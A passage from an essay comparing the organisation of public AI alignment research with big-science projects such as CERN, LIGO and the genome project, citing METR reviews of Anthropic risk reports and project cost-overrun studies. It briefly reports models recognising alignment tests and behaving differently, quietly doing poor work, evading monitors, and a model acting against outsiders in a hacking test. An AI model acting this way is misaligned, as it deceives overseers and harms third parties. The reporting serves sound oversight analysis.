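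At this rate, the length would grow about a hundredfold (2^(24/3.6)) during one of the Human Brain Project's two-year grants. Over ten years it would double 33 times, and no one can sensibly forecast that far ahead.

The trend is less simple than the headline number. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but that the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

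Everyday work is also harder for AI models than tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly than the trend predicted.

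Even a much slower trend would upset a ten-year plan. If the length of tasks doubled only once a year, it would grow about a thousandfold in a decade.

This strengthens the case for the advice a committee gave American biologists in 1988 not to build large sequencing centres until the technology had improved. Tests of AI models become outdated even faster than sequencing machines did. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) states that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the top for the tests to measure further progress.

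The biologists could wait ten years because the genome would still be there to study. A government that waited ten years to concentrate its alignment research might find that companies had already built the systems it was worried about. LIGO's 21 years between reorganisation and discovery are a poor guide for the same reason. An alignment programme could still promise its researchers long contracts and a steady supply of computing, as long as they could change their research questions every few months.

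### Companies own the instrument

CERN's member states own the laboratory that runs its accelerator, so when costs overran in 2001, they could send in reviewers and expect answers. A public AI safety institute lacks this authority over the AI systems it most needs to study, because other organizations own them.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

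The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reasoned just as carefully and concluded that the monitoring was stronger.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. In September it had also promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to what its own employees have. The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has close social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants.

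METR has been more willing to disagree than this criticism suggests. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Gyges is right, though, that METR lacks authority. The US National Science Foundation, which funded LIGO, could withhold construction money until the plans improved, whereas METR can only publish a criticism and hope the company acts on it.

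Better governance, such as an excellent scientific board, can't ensure that an institute sees the model it most wants to examine. The Human Brain Project's reformers could give outside scientists seats on a board because the project controlled its own money and platforms, but an institute doesn't control companies' models. CERN's example is therefore more useful for running a shared computing centre than for studying those models, where a government needs a legal right of access or something valuable to offer in return.

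### Findings that nobody can publish

The genome laboratories released their data within a day, and anyone could check or use it. Some alignment findings would be dangerous to release this way. For example, a full account of how a model evaded its monitors could help an attacker do the same.

Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable aim, since publishing a faster way to build AI might make everyone less safe. But a company that only wanted to protect its profits would have the same aim, so readers can't tell which motive led to the redactions.

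METR had negotiated the right to disclose when its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are. This arrangement is much better than the European Commission's use of an anonymous jury in 2013.

LIGO, which shared its data only with members, is a more useful model here than the genome project. But LIGO had more than a thousand members, many of whom had good reason to look for mistakes, while METR's October review was written by three people. If governments want to keep dangerous findings secret, they will have to let many more independent scientists see them, or errors could go unnoticed for years.

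### No agreed end point

A genome laboratory could count the DNA bases it had left to sequence, but alignment researchers have no comparable measure of their remaining work. The obvious substitute is a model's score on behavioural tests, but these scores are becoming harder to trust.

In November, METR's *Notes* published an investigation by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The alignment tests often looked fake or contained an obvious temptation to misbehave. A model that recognises such a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards, so a better score could mean the model is safer or just better at spotting tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations.

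Neither the genome project nor LIGO had this problem. A piece of DNA has the same sequence whether or not anyone is reading it.

The genome project's targets are therefore risky to copy. If a ministry paid alignment teams for raising test scores, some would raise the scores without making any model safer. The 2014 complaint from the Human Brain Project's critics applies more directly. They wanted its scientists to say in advance what result would show that a simulation was wrong, and an alignment team can do the same even though nobody can define complete success.

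In September, a METR group built a monitor that blocks individual actions by an AI agent. The group wrote a list that a funder can check, with the claims that would have to be true for the monitor to work, the evidence for each and the gaps.

### Testing models and advising ministers

Unlike CERN, public AI safety institutes have to advise governments at short notice on whether a new AI system is dangerous, so a research megaproject is only a partial comparison. A public health laboratory may be closer, because it identifies new infections for the government and also studies how they spread.

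Routine testing can produce good research questions. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs in the British institute's hacking test of July 2026. The institute and the company then investigated why. A pure research centre with no testing duties might never have come across the behaviour.

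This weakens the argument for moving alignment research to a separate laboratory, which would be better protected from urgent work but less likely to come across such surprises. A split like LIGO's, between a laboratory and a wider collaboration, could help. An institute could have one team test models to a deadline and leave another free to follow up odd results.

### AI systems as part of the workforce

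The genome project needed many skilled people to do dull work. An alignment programme starting now could give much of the routine work to AI.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The baseline was March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI systems that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

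That forecast is much less certain than the present speed-up, which is itself uncertain. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress was accelerating mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Some alignment research can be checked this way, but the field also requires judgement about which experiments are worth doing.

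METR tested this kind of judgement by asking models to design new evaluations, which is much of what a safety institute's researchers do. Its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But while METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" a year ago, it now rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

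When AI does more of the work, checking takes up a larger share of the researchers' time. METR found in March that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed an automatic test. Suppose a team spends 70 per cent of its time on work that AI can do ten times as fast, and the other 30 per cent on checking, which AI can't speed up. The whole project then goes about 2.7 times as fast, and checking takes up about 81 per cent of the team's time.

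Checking is harder still in alignment research, because the AI doing the work might be misaligned. Anthropic's risk report considers the risk that models quietly do poor work across many tasks. Funders can't assume that agreement among ten AI systems is as strong evidence as agreement among ten independent scientists, especially if the systems are all copies of one model.

If five people with enough computing can do what once took thirty, a government has less reason to assemble a consortium of a hundred institutions. It has more reason to pay for shared computers and for experienced people whose whole job is to find mistakes in other teams' results. A budget based on the Human Brain Project's would probably spend too much on staff overall and too little on shared computers and people to check results.

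### A few famous projects

People who write about big science keep returning to the same examples, such as CERN and the genome project, which are famous because they succeeded, and the Superconducting Super Collider, which is famous because it failed visibly. They rarely mention projects that finished with ordinary results, though these may have been run in the same way as the successes.

With so few cases, it is easy to find a pattern that is only chance. Suppose a writer compares three successful projects with one failure and considers twenty features, such as a single director or an outside review board. Suppose every project has a 50 per cent chance of having each feature, and none of the features affects success. For any one feature, the chance that all three successes have it and the failure lacks it is 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the twenty features fits this pattern,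 and so looks like a lesson, is 1 − (15/16)^20, or about 72 per cent.

This is less of a problem in cases where one project changed its management but kept its goal, as LIGO did. But such cases are rare, and most of the people who describe them took part. Barry Barish is a major source for the account of his own rescue of LIGO. NIH staff assessed NIH's own brain research programme, and the most favourable report on the Human Brain Project came from experts its funder had appointed. These people rarely conclude that their own decisions made no difference, though they know a great deal and saw much that an outsider might have missed.

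### What larger samples can show

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, has spent decades collecting data on large projects to get around this problem. In 2002 he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. About nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28 per cent. Honest mistakes should include overestimates as well as underestimates, and forecasters should learn from them, but the estimates had not improved in 70 years. The researchers concluded that promoters had often deliberately misled people to get their projects approved.

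*How Big Things Get Done*, a 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, uses a database of more than 16,000 projects. Only 8.5 per cent of them met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits.

Even these are not random samples. The 2002 study used projects for which the researchers could get reliable figures. Critics, including the engineering researcher Peter Love, also point out that the size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured against. An early estimate often describes a simpler project than the one that eventually gets built.

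Still, this evidence makes the individual stories more believable. The low first estimates for the Super Collider and the Large Hadron Collider look like normal behaviour by people who want approval, so a government planning an AI laboratory should expect low estimates too and keep money in reserve. Flyvbjerg and Gardner also found that projects made of many identical parts, such as solar farms, tend to have small overruns, which is another reason to start with a modest computing centre and enlarge it later.

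These databases are much less useful for judging research. A railway's benefits are fairly easy to define, and its planners know roughly what they will get if they finish it. By cost and schedule alone, LIGO's first detectors would count as a success and NASA's James Webb Space Telescope as a failure. The detectors came in close to budget but found no gravitational waves. Webb launched 14 years later than first planned and cost about $10 billion, but astronomers are delighted with it.

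A better study would start with a complete list of science projects and follow their results as well as their costs. The US Government Accountability Office already reports every year on all of NASA's major projects, including little-known ones. It looks mainly at cost, schedule and technical progress, so someone would still have to judge the scientific results, preferably without knowing how each project had been managed.

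Another approach is to compare winners with applicants who narrowly lost. In 2011, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren did this for ordinary NIH grants and found that winning one led to only about one extra publication over five years, partly because many losers found other funding. The European Commission could have done something similar with the four flagship finalists it rejected in 2013, although four is a very small sample.

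Britain's AI Security Institute has a better opportunity, because its Alignment Project turned down hundreds of applicants. It could track the applicants who came closest to winning and, in a few years, ask outside experts to compare their work with the winners'.
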